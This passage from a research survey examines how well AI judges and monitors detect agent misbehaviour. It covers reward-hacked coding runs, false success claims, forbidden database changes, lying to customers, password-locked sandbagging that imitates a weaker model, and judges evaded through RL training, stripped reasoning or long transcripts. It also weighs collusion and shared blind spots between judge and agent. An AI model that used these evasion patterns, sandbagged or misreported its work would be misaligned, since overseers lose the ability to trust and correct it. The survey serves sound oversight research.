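Researchers can cover many more kinds of hack by having a model write the examples. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* used this method to build TRACE, the set of coding-agent transcripts on which the judges in RH-Detect did badly. For each hacked transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 received a description of one of 54 types of hack and wrote a long conversation in which a coding agent gradually commits it. For the benign transcripts, it wrote conversations that resemble a particular hack but don't contain it. The final set has 268 hacked transcripts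 and 249 benign ones.

Although the hacks were planted, the labels still depended partly on human judgment. A model asked to write a hack may produce something that does not count as one, so software engineers reviewed every transcript and rejected about a fifth. They agreed well, but not perfectly, on whether a hack was present (kappa = 0.78).

The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared several in a group. These figures are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for hacked and benign transcripts, not the share of hacks it caught. On a set with TRACE's proportions, tossing a coin would score about 50%, so 45% is very poor. Claude Opus 4.5 scored low because it was too cautious about flagging hacks. When it read transcripts one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks.

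The single-transcript result may be due as much to the prompt as to the difficulty of the hacks. In RH-Detect, cheaper judges also read these transcripts one at a time and classified roughly three quarters correctly, whereas a judge with a macro F1 of 45% would have classified only about half correctly.

Comparing transcripts probably helps because the judge can measure an odd one against normal work. This suits reinforcement learning, where a model makes several attempts at each task. However, judges identified the type of hack better when 90% of a group was benign than when only 25% was. Comparison will therefore help less if a hack has spread to most of a model's attempts, which is when developers most need to detect it.

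Judges missed many hacks because the users in the transcripts accepted the agent's work without recognizing them, and the judges treated this as proof that nothing was wrong. Judges also excused agents that openly described their shortcuts. A developer could reduce the first error by telling the judge that a user's approval is not evidence of good behavior, though approval may matter when the user understands a shortcut and wants it anyway.

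#### Finding the command that was the hack

A flag on a million-character transcript is of limited use unless it shows the reviewer where to look. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, built HackBench to test whether judges can identify the exact commands that made up a hack. They took real transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research and had a model insert hacking commands, such as an edit that makes the scorer keep the best result instead of the average. The model then changed later outputs to match. Two other models checked the result, and people settled the models' disagreements.

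HackBench contains 128 transcripts with inserted hacks and 41 with natural ones. The median transcript has 264 commands, and the median hack consists of one command. Claude Opus 5 did best, with average recall of 73%, precision of 70% and F1 of 65%. GLM-5.2 did worst, with an F1 of 32%.

This scoring is strict. If the hack is one command and the judge names both that command and a harmless one, its F1 is only 67%, although a reviewer would find the hack immediately. The scores therefore do not mean that Claude Opus 5 would overlook a third of hacked runs. Every transcript contains a hack, which makes the test easy in another respect and means it cannot measure how often a judge would accuse an honest agent.

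The natural hacks also favor one judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Li and colleagues used it to search for them. Any hacks it missed are absent from the benchmark. It had the second-highest recall of the eight judges.

When Li and colleagues insert a hack, they can be nearly certain where it is, but the surrounding run is unnatural. The original agent never planned the hack and wrote its later commands without knowledge of it. A judge might find the inserted command easier to spot because it is out of character, or harder because nothing else in the transcript hints at it. The natural hacks avoid this problem, but they are few, and their labels depend on a search.

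### Checking the system's own records

When an agent works for an airline or a shop, the company's database often shows whether the agent did what it told the customer it had done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses such records to study false success, in which an agent says it has finished a task when it has not. The main data are 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and software compares the final database with the correct one. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent claimed success, for example by confirming a refund it never issued. In another 753, it admitted it could not finish or handed the customer to someone else.

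The database shows whether the task failed, but what the agent claimed has to be determined separately. Advani did this by checking the agent's last message against lists of phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot". People agreed with the result on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

Five models judged a sample of these runs under several prompts, and none could separate false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65. Confident closing messages tended to mislead them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the closing message, but a prompt that included the full task specification did no better. The judges rated runs where the agent admitted a problem as more clearly failed than false successes. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better.

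Advani also trained simple classifiers on the words in the transcripts, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data. Advani's other comparison, which assumes that people can review 10% of runs, is unfair to the judge. A classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%, but the precision figures reported alongside imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with almost half of the judge's. Flagging a tenth of a sample like the judge's can catch at most about 21% of the false successes, however good the judge is. The classifier still has a clearly higher AUROC, which this difference does not affect.

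On a second benchmark, AppWorld, the judges were given only the sequence of the agent's calls to other programs. Their best AUROC was 0.54, while a classifier trained on such sequences reached 0.95. The sequences therefore contained enough information, but the judges did not recognize which patterns went with failure.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied forbidden actions on the same airline and retail tasks, recording every change to the database in 2,160 runs. In one run, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. The agent canceled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of runs and passed 92% of the runs that the benchmark failed. Yet it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged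 a run twice, so a judge's consistency is poor evidence of its accuracy.

Two people then labeled 120 of the runs. They found 53 in which the agent made the wrong decision about whether or how to change the database, including 11 in which it made a forbidden change. They considered 55 runs fully correct. The simple rule in the table flags a run if the agent changed the database when the task did not call for a change, or failed to change it when the task called for one.

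| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, with or without the policy | 10–11 | 6–9 | 0–1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |

GPT-4.1-mini failed even though the forbidden change was in the transcript and some versions of its prompt included the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol was much better without the policy. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also rejected most of the correct runs. The added information made this judge stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad.

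The rule caught all 11 cases of forbidden changes because Im included only runs in which the agent had made a change the task did not call for, and the rule flags every such run. The 53 wrong decisions allow a fairer comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 34 of them and the rule caught 24, but GPT-5.6 Sol also wrongly failed 11 fully correct runs, while the rule failed 2.

In this study, the database shows that the agent made a change, but people still had to judge whether the decision was right. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, had a kappa of 0.48 on this question before they discussed their disagreements. Their kappa on whether the agent had followed the policy was only 0.31, even after they had met to agree on the criteria.

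### When a plain rule beats a judge

A rule that checks the database is unaffected by how polite the conversation is, always returns the same answer for the same run, and costs almost nothing to apply. But someone must be able to state in advance what counts as a violation. Im's rule uses the benchmark's answer key to determine whether each task calls for a change, and a company's real requests have no answer key. Im suggests that a company could specify for each type of request whether the agent should change anything. This would not be enough for cancellations, because the airline allows them for some tickets and forbids them for others, so the rule would need to look up the ticket.

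Writing such rules may not take much work. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned tau2-bench's airline policy into 16 rules in a single step. The rules gave the right answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests and blocked none of the 49 database changes in the benchmark's correct solutions. According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), such rules help only when the system's records show whether an action is allowed, the agent's tools do not already prevent forbidden actions, and the tasks give agents a chance to take them. Much reward hacking does not meet the first condition, because no record shows whether an optimization is legitimate.

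Rules also miss behavior that nobody foresaw when writing them. The two rules in *Hacking or Just Failing?* caught none of the runs in which the agent added extra orders. Im's rule missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions. In 25 of those 29, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. Running a judge alongside a rule catches more. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, the rules and Gemini together caught all 14 known exploits with one false alarm, although neither would have caught the unfamiliar exploit.

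Classifiers like Advani's learn their own rules from labeled examples. They are fast, but they depend on the wording of the setting they were trained on. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new setting, they recovered most of the loss. An agent that learned to avoid the telltale words could probably evade such a classifier. Rewriting honest admissions of failure as confident claims changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20% to 25% of cases.

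Even a rule that reliably identifies violations does not show why an agent committed them. *The Agent Knew* (2026) found that when agents built on open-weight models violate tau2-bench's policy, it is usually because they did not check it. They rarely conclude that an action is forbidden and then take it anyway. A researcher who wants to know whether agents knowingly break rules therefore has to establish what each agent knew, though a company that only wants to prevent wrongful cancellations does not.

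Checks by a model can also fail because the model isn't shown the information it needs. Im tried having a second model approve each database change before it went through. In one run, this model rejected a valid change to an order five times because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status was in the record, but the software cut each message off after 800 characters, and the status began at character 950. A rule that queries the database directly would have avoided this error.

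### Establishing what the agent knew

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents KnownLieBench, a test that checks whether an agent knows the truth before giving it a reason to lie. The agent plays a customer-service representative, and a written rule determines what the customer is owed. The agent first reads the rule and the customer's record, with no customer present and nothing to gain, and says whether the customer is entitled to, for example, a refund to the original card. Only agents that answer correctly go on to the scored conversation, where they learn that the company would rather not pay but are never told to lie.

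The 112 cases include 48 in which refusing the customer is right, so a judge cannot do well by treating every refusal as a lie. The judge, GPT-5.1, reads each conversation and must quote any false claim it reports. Software then checks that the agent wrote those words, which prevents the judge from inventing evidence. By this measure, GPT-5.5 never lied for the company's benefit, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in more than half of the conversations.

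The project also set a standard for admitting a judge. Two people labeled 60 conversations. The developers used 30 of them while writing the judge's prompt and kept the other 30 for a final test. A judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 and a false positive rate of at most 15% on both sets. GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed, and three others failed. Stating a pass mark and holding back half of the labels makes this validation better than most of the small checks described earlier.

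This rule uses "false positive rate" to mean the share of the judge's lie verdicts that people rejected, or one minus precision, rather than the usual share of honest conversations flagged as lies. It therefore changes with the base rate of lies. Suppose a judge has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 10% of honest conversations. If half of the sample consists of lies, 10% of the judge's lie verdicts are wrong and it passes. If an agent lies in only 5% of conversations, 68% of those verdicts are wrong.

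A separate control suggests that GPT-5.1 does better than this on simple conversations. When agents had no incentive to lie, it reported lies in at most 2.1% of any listed model's conversations. Even if all of those verdicts were mistakes, its false positive rate on these conversations would be only about 2%. The rate could be higher when an agent is under pressure, since those conversations contain more sales talk and half-truths.

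Sets of 30 are also too small for a firm pass mark. If half of the items are lies, one extra error lowers kappa by about 0.07. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the first set by roughly one item, with a kappa of 0.64, then agreed perfectly with people on the second. The choice of judge mattered even among those that passed. When Claude Haiku 4.5 regraded conversations from three agents, the lie rates it found differed from GPT-5.1's by 6.8 percentage points on average and by up to 16. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed, differed by only 3.4 points on average. Every judge still found that agents lied more when told to, so the main comparison does not depend on the choice of judge.

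The initial question confirms only that the agent knows what the customer is owed. It doesn't show whether the agent knew that a fee or deadline it mentioned was false. In about a third of the conversations counted as lies for the company's benefit, the agent told the customer about the correct option at some point, so its lie may have concerned something else. Excluding those conversations lowers the average lie rate from 21.9% to 14.7%.

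### Sandbagging behind a password

To be certain that a model is sandbagging, researchers can train it to perform badly unless its prompt contains a password. If the password restores its performance, the model had the ability even when it performed badly.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used such models in a contest between two teams of researchers. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five odd but harmless habits to mislead the other team, the auditors. The auditors had 160 hours to identify the sandbaggers. They read transcripts, used language models to compare them with those of a weaker model known to be honest, tried prompts that might draw out hidden abilities, and examined the models' internal activity. In a second phase of 80 hours, they could also train the models. The percentages are the auditors'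 stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on computer-security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model disguised as a larger one | 95% | 95% |

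In phase one, the auditors were right about only one of the five models, Oak. If they had called every model honest, they would have been right about three. They wrongly named Cedar as the only model that should be released. They were right about Oak partly by luck, because they were most suspicious of its results on general reasoning questions, where it was not sandbagging.

Cedar escaped detection because its makers had trained it to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, a real, weaker model. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it answered 8 instead of 11, with reasoning much like the weaker model's mistaken attempt. Yew was an actual copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked weak for its size. The auditors suspected Yew of sandbagging and trusted Cedar, the actual sandbagger. If an imitation is good enough, a single transcript contains no evidence of sandbagging,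 so a more capable judge would be no more accurate.

This contest tested teams and their methods, so it gives no error rate for a transcript judge, and five models are too few to estimate the teams' error rate. It is also probably a harder test than current practice presents. Cedar and Oak were trained to sandbag, so they did not need to reason about it. A model that decides on its own to underperform may have to reason through the decision in writing, as the prompted sandbaggers in MALT often did. Nobody knows where a future sandbagger would fall between these two cases.

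Training the models worked better than reading. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, though the auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's security challenges during the contest. Such training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less to an evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do, because the training reveals the ability either way. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that sandbags to protect its own goal might resist such training better than one locked with a password.

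## Experiments that change what the judge reads

Researchers can test which parts of a transcript a judge relies on by changing one thing, such as deleting the agent's reasoning or adding hours of harmless work, and having the judge read the run again. These experiments are useful because a judge's score on a fixed set of transcripts doesn't show what it relied on. Training also changes transcripts, though no one plans it. When a judge's verdicts affect a model's reward, the model gradually shifts toward behavior the judge doesn't flag.

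### Removing the agent's reasoning

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected hacks of command-line tasks in which automated tests decide whether the agent succeeded. They told agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. This produced 3,632 hacks on 331 tasks. A language model classified the runs, and people spot-checked the results.

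GPT-5.4 then judged each hack in three versions. For the "sanitized" version, a model rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of hacking. The "stripped" version contained only the agent's commands and their outputs. The same 2,352 honest runs, which had an average suspicion score of 0.18, served as the comparison each time.

| Version of the hacks | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate | Average suspicion score |
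|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Sanitized | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Stripped | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

Recall almost halved, although AUROC fell by only 0.05. Hacks stripped of their reasoning still scored far above a typical honest run, but a 5% false positive rate requires a threshold above 95% of honest runs. The averages in the table suggest that this threshold was about 0.77 or higher and that the stripped hacks below it had an average score of at least 0.68. A team that could accept more false alarms would therefore lose much less recall when the reasoning is missing. The threshold also depends on only about 118 high-scoring honest runs. Every task in the set can be hacked, so a few of those runs may be unnoticed hacks, which would have pushed the threshold up.

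The drop from 0.82 to 0.44 overstates the effect of removing the reasoning. As Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) point out in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, the original transcripts still contained the instruction to hack, which the other two versions leave out. The drop from 0.62 to 0.44 is a fairer measure. Belenky and colleagues also used a model to search the sanitized runs and found leftover references to the hacking assignment in 34% of them. These references don't seem to have helped the judge much, because its recall was 0.71 on a test sample without them.

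A bigger problem is that Bercovich and colleagues removed the reasoning only from the hacks, so the judge compared them with honest runs that still had theirs. If a developer hides an agent's reasoning, it disappears from the honest runs too. Those runs might then look more or less suspicious. If they looked more suspicious, the threshold would rise and recall would fall further. METR avoided this problem in MALT by editing the reasoning from all runs in the same way.

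*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that recall can be misleading without a matched comparison. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct runs and gave a fairly small judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left both texts unchanged, so the judge could not detect them. Its recall on these faults was still 34% to 76%, because it flagged the same share of the original, correct runs.

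Mohammadi recommends subtracting the judge's flag rate on the original runs from its flag rate on the faulty copies, which gives Youden's J calculated on matched pairs. For faults that spoiled the task's outcome, the judge's recall was 84% but the difference was only 39 points. For faults that left the outcome intact, recall was 45% and the difference was 5 points, so the judge was close to guessing.

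### Why some misbehavior is harder to see without reasoning

Some hacks require an unusual action, such as replacing a system program, that remains in the transcript after the reasoning is removed. Others look like ordinary work. Bercovich and colleagues found that rewriting the reasoning hurt detection most when the agent used a trivially simple method that happened to pass the tests, or when it satisfied the letter of the task but not its purpose. An honest agent that misunderstood the task might write the same code.

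Belenky and colleagues found a similar divide when they trained a very small detector on commands and outputs alone. The hacks it caught tended to include commands that inspected the checking scripts, while those it missed consisted mostly of routine file browsing. At a false positive rate of 5%, its recall was 0.23, compared with 0.83 for a detector of the same design that could also read the reasoning.

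Removing the reasoning also made the judge's performance vary more between agents. With the original transcripts, the judge's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98 for all three agents in *Terminal Wrench*. With stripped transcripts, it was 0.95 for GPT-5.4's hacks but 0.88 for Gemini's.

Judges also need context to tell whether some actions are harmful. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that copies an image, which could be part of a backup or a theft. Judges generally became moderately worse at detecting harmful tasks when they saw only the agent's actions, without its reasoning or the user's instructions. Because both were removed, the missing reasoning may not explain the whole decline. In rare cases, seeing the reasoning made a judge worse, apparently because the judge overanalyzed a harmful action and decided it was benign.

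The agent's reasoning helps the judge most when the label depends on what the agent knew or intended. This fits METR's results on MALT, where hiding the reasoning hurt the detection of sandbagging but not of reward hacking. Deception is an intermediate case because company records may prove that an agent's statement was false, but the judge also needs evidence that the agent knew it was false.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tests the extreme case, in which nothing in the transcript distinguishes one kind of run from the other, so no improvement in the judge can help. Judges' accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% whether the transcript had 2 turns or 64.

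### Long transcripts

Agents often do a lot of harmless work before a harmful step. Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), measured how this affects judges built on leading models. According to the summary in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, the judges missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of benign activity. A judge that misses 3% of such actions in short transcripts could therefore miss from 6% to 90% in long ones.

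*Paranoid Monitors* reports a different problem at much shorter lengths. In artificially extended runs of a simulated bank-transfer task, standard judges gave benign runs higher average suspicion scores than malicious ones once transcripts passed 30,000 tokens. When a model first extracted the facts and then judged them in a separate step, malicious runs again scored clearly higher, even in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens from RH-Detect, so their results provide almost no evidence about judges at these lengths.

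Session length affects some judges much more than others. In a condition of *The Oversight Gap* where judges had enough information to tell the runs apart, two of the seven were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. The short-session results did not indicate which two would do badly on long ones.

Human labels suggest that length matters in real agent runs too. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs. Three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third of the collection, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. These judges were assessing success, not misbehavior. Longer runs may involve harder tasks, so length may not be the cause.

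The effect of length on a judge's accuracy varies, at least when judges grade long written answers. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), accuracy generally fell as answers got longer on three of six datasets. On a fourth it was highest for answers somewhat shorter than average, and on a fifth some judges did better on longer answers. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction for length and has to measure its effect on the transcripts being judged.

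Differences in length can also distort comparisons between agents. Ameur and colleagues derived the error that results when an evaluator corrects every agent's flag rate with the same recall R and false positive rate F. If the judge's true rates for a particular agent are Rₐ and Fₐ, and b is that agent's true rate of misbehavior, the error is:

error in the corrected estimate = [b × (Rₐ − R) + (1 − b) × (Fₐ − F)] / (R − F)

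Suppose two agents each cheat in 10% of runs. The judge catches 87% of the first agent's cheating but only 50% of the second's, because the second agent's transcripts are longer. It wrongly flags 5% of both agents' benign runs. If the evaluator uses the first agent's error rates to correct both results, the estimated cheating rates are 10% and 5.5%, so the second agent appears to cheat only about half as often. Having the judge vote several times does not reliably fix this, because if it is usually wrong about a certain kind of transcript, the majority vote will be wrong even more often.

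### Training a model against a judge

Unlike the agents in the experiments above, an agent trained with reinforcement learning can adapt to the judge. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems in which it could cheat by overwriting the test function. A larger model, Qwen3 235B, judged each response, and the responses it flagged lost reward. The share of these hacks that came with a block of explanatory text after the code was 5% without a judge and 29% with one.

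This increase shows that training under a judge changed what the hacks looked like, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations misled the judge. Across all training runs, the correlation between the presence of such a block and the judge's accuracy on hacks was only −0.03. Many small features may have had a combined effect, or the analysis may have missed the feature that mattered most.

Wong and colleagues tried four judges that had performed about equally well on a validation set before training. During training, the more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy, and the models trained under them tended to solve more problems honestly. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse. The validation set had predicted none of these differences.

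Checking one judge against another would have missed part of the decline, because the model had learned something that misled judges in general. In three runs where Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of the other three judges fell by 30% to 34%, although they were not used in the training.

In another environment, the model wrote short biographies and could earn more reward by inventing facts. The first judge gave no protection, but an improved setup, including a more capable judge and a lower threshold, reduced hacking by 86 percentage points compared with training without a judge. These results all come from one small model that wrote no chain of thought, so the effects could differ in larger models.

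#### Penalties and screening

*Steering RL Training*, an earlier benchmark with the same programming loophole, compares penalties, which subtract reward from flagged responses, with screening, which drops those responses from training. Without either, the trained model hacked in about 79% of its evaluation attempts. With a monitor that was always right, penalties reduced this to about 0% and screening to 0.9%. Screening removed every successful hack from training, but the model kept overwriting the test function in otherwise correct responses, and did so more often as training went on.

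The choice is harder when the monitor makes mistakes. When monitors gave random wrong answers 10% or 30% of the time, penalties still suppressed hacking better than screening did, but they also harmed the model's programming more, probably because honest solutions were sometimes penalized too.

The benchmark and the later study had conflicting results on how real monitors compare with artificial ones. In the benchmark, penalties from a classifier that read the model's internal activity eliminated hacking, even though the classifier was only 80% accurate during training. With an artificial monitor that was 90% accurate, the hacking rate still averaged 15%. In the later study, Wong and colleagues found artificial monitors at least as good as real ones.

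The benchmark's result comes from three training runs per setting, and a single bad run accounts for the 15%. The later study used ten runs per setting and trained for twice as long, so its result is more reliable. The benchmark's classifier was also trained on examples of the hack it was meant to catch, while the standard classifier in the later study was trained on other kinds of data.

#### Higher scores without better answers

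*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that arose unintentionally. Su was training models to answer factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. In one of 16 training runs, judged accuracy on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95% after roughly 400 training steps.

The answers had not improved. In a sample of 150 from the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% as correct, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer, compared with 8.0% before training. It is unclear why the 31.3% is so far below the earlier 95%, but either way, most of the answers GPT-4o accepted were wrong.

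The formatting of the answers had changed. To test whether this explained the scores, Su had a model reformat answers from other training runs without changing their content. GPT-4o's accuracy scores for those answers rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. GPT-4o therefore had a general bias toward a certain style, which one training run had happened to produce.

Several common safeguards failed to reveal the problem. The test questions were new to the model, but the same judge scored them. The judge was also consistent, and its totals stayed between 32% and 34% when it graded the same answers five times. It had the correct answers too, and similar help had made CAISI's judges more reliable. Su found the error by checking whether the text contained the correct answer, a crude test that did not depend on the judge.

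Su has since switched to a much shorter judge prompt and has not seen the problem again. Because the problem had appeared in only one of 16 runs, Su would need 47 clean runs in a row to show with 95% confidence that it had become rarer. Su reports many clean runs but does not say how many.

#### Finding when hacking begins

Su noticed the problem because the score jumped suddenly. A slower rise could have been mistaken for real improvement. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies such cases with CHERRL, a training environment in which the judge has a known bias. The reward is an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The researchers can subtract the bonus to see whether the answers are improving by the ordinary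 judge's standards.

The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight combinations of task and feature. Models trained with a biased judge were also worse at following instructions, scoring 24% to 27% on a separate test, compared with 33% for a model trained without the bias.

Wang and colleagues define the start of hacking as the first training step at which the bonus contributes noticeably to the reward and the feature is common among high-scoring answers. They repeated the calculation with 12 combinations of cutoffs. In four of the six runs, the resulting starting points were within 14 steps of each other. In one run, they ranged from step 301 to step 443, so hacking had no clear start.

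The team then tested whether an AI agent could find these dates from the training log. The agent saw the prompts, answers and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and narrowed down when the change began. The best version of the agent found hacking in all six runs. Its dates were off by 120 steps in total, 82 of them in the run without a clear start. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also found hacking in every run, but its total error was between 198 and 420 steps, depending on the model it used.

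A simpler judge read three answers at each of 16 training steps and assessed each step separately. It found nothing in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores did not help. An answer that praises itself may look normal until it is compared with earlier ones. The simpler judge also read far fewer answers than the agents could, which may explain part of the difference.

All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison does not measure how often the agent would flag an honest run. Each run also had only one built-in bias, whereas an ordinary judge may have several.

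Five of the researchers checked whether people can see the same features by labeling 120 answers without knowing which training step each came from. They agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.90), but they knew which feature to look for. People reading the logs without that hint would probably find the task much harder.

### When a judge needs fresh labels

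A judge's error rates apply only to transcripts like the ones used to measure them. Longer runs, hidden reasoning, a new agent or further training can make those measurements obsolete. Hacks produced on request may also be a poor substitute for hacks that arise on their own. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors trained on requested hacks often fail on hacks that emerge during training. This limits what researchers can learn from *Terminal Wrench*, where every hack was requested.

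The new labels need to come from people or from software that checks the result directly. A second model is a poor substitute because the judges in Wong and colleagues' study lost accuracy together. The labeled runs should also include some that the judge passed.

During training, a fairly small random sample can be enough for such a check, because hacks usually become common if the judge stops working. If 20% of a model's current attempts are hacks, a random sample of 150 attempts will include about 30. If the judge caught only 15 of those, its recall would be between 33% and 67%, clearly below the 87% measured earlier.

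Random checks by people also work better than old error rates when evaluators compare agents. Ameur and colleagues simulated an evaluation of four agents in which the judge's errors depended on the transcript. Correcting for these errors with a single pair of error rates never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 trials. When people labeled a random sample of runs and the evaluator combined those labels with the judge's verdicts, the average error was below 0.3 percentage points for every agent.

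An evaluator who checks results often enough will eventually see a misleading one by chance. In another set of simulations, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each of up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations. A method designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider. The method works only if the agent stays the same. A model in training keeps changing, so labels from an earlier version cannot simply be pooled with labels from the current one.

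## Shared errors, favoritism and collusion between judge and agent

A judge that wrongly clears an agent may share the agent's blind spot, prefer work from its own model family, believe the agent's account of events, or protect the agent on purpose. The verdict is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, a judge from another developer may not favor the agent's model family, but it can still make mistakes common to models from every developer.

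| Cause | How the judge goes wrong | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | It fails to recognize certain misbehavior | It misses that misbehavior in any agent's runs, and so do judges from other developers |
| Favoritism | It is too lenient toward its own work or a related model's | It is more lenient than outside judges on its own family's runs, but not on comparable runs by other agents |
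| Adopting the agent's viewpoint | It accepts the agent's explanation | It clears agents from any family, but flags the same actions once evaluators remove the explanation |
| Collusion | It recognizes the misbehavior and conceals it | It reports the misbehavior when its verdict has no consequences for the agent, or when it believes people are watching |

Shared errors can also look like favoritism. If a judge and an agent learned the same false belief, the judge will approve the agent's mistakes that follow from it, even if the judge cannot tell who did the work.

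### Shared errors

Evaluators sometimes run two judges and review every run that either one flags. If each judge misses 10% of misbehaving runs, it is tempting to multiply the rates and expect the pair to miss only 1%. That works only if the misses are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 runs involve misbehavior, 100 of them use a trick that neither judge recognizes, and both judges catch the other 900. Each judge misses 10% of the runs, and so does the pair. When the misses overlap only partly, the result depends on each judge's miss rate m and the correlation ρ between their misses:

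share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Runs missed by both judges (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.21 | 29 |
| 0.56 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 |

The two middle correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had models pick the better of two answers. The average correlation between errors was 0.21 in a panel of ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. It was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, even though these stronger judges made fewer errors and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. A standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), gives the number of independent judges equivalent to a panel of n judges with average error correlation ρ. The ten small judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and the three strong ones to 1.4.

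Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between strong judges from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The average correlation between a strong judge and a small one was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six strong ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strong judges from different developers, without the others, reached 93.3%.

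Some of this similarity may come from wrong labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same error. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and two strong judges each err independently on 5% of items. Their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33, compared with only about 0.07 between one of them and a weak judge that errs independently on a third of items. Wrong labels could therefore produce much of the pattern in these results. Hossain and colleagues report that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation in their ten-judge panel, but those judges make so many real errors that a few wrong labels have little effect on it.

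*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even less independence among nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labeled each item. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges, and its majority vote was no better than the best single model. Kohli chose to include many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

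*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models are with a version of Cohen's kappa. In its simplest form, this metric compares how often the models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance, given their accuracy.

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match in this way on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full version of the measure also accounts for whether the models chose the same wrong answer and how confident they were.

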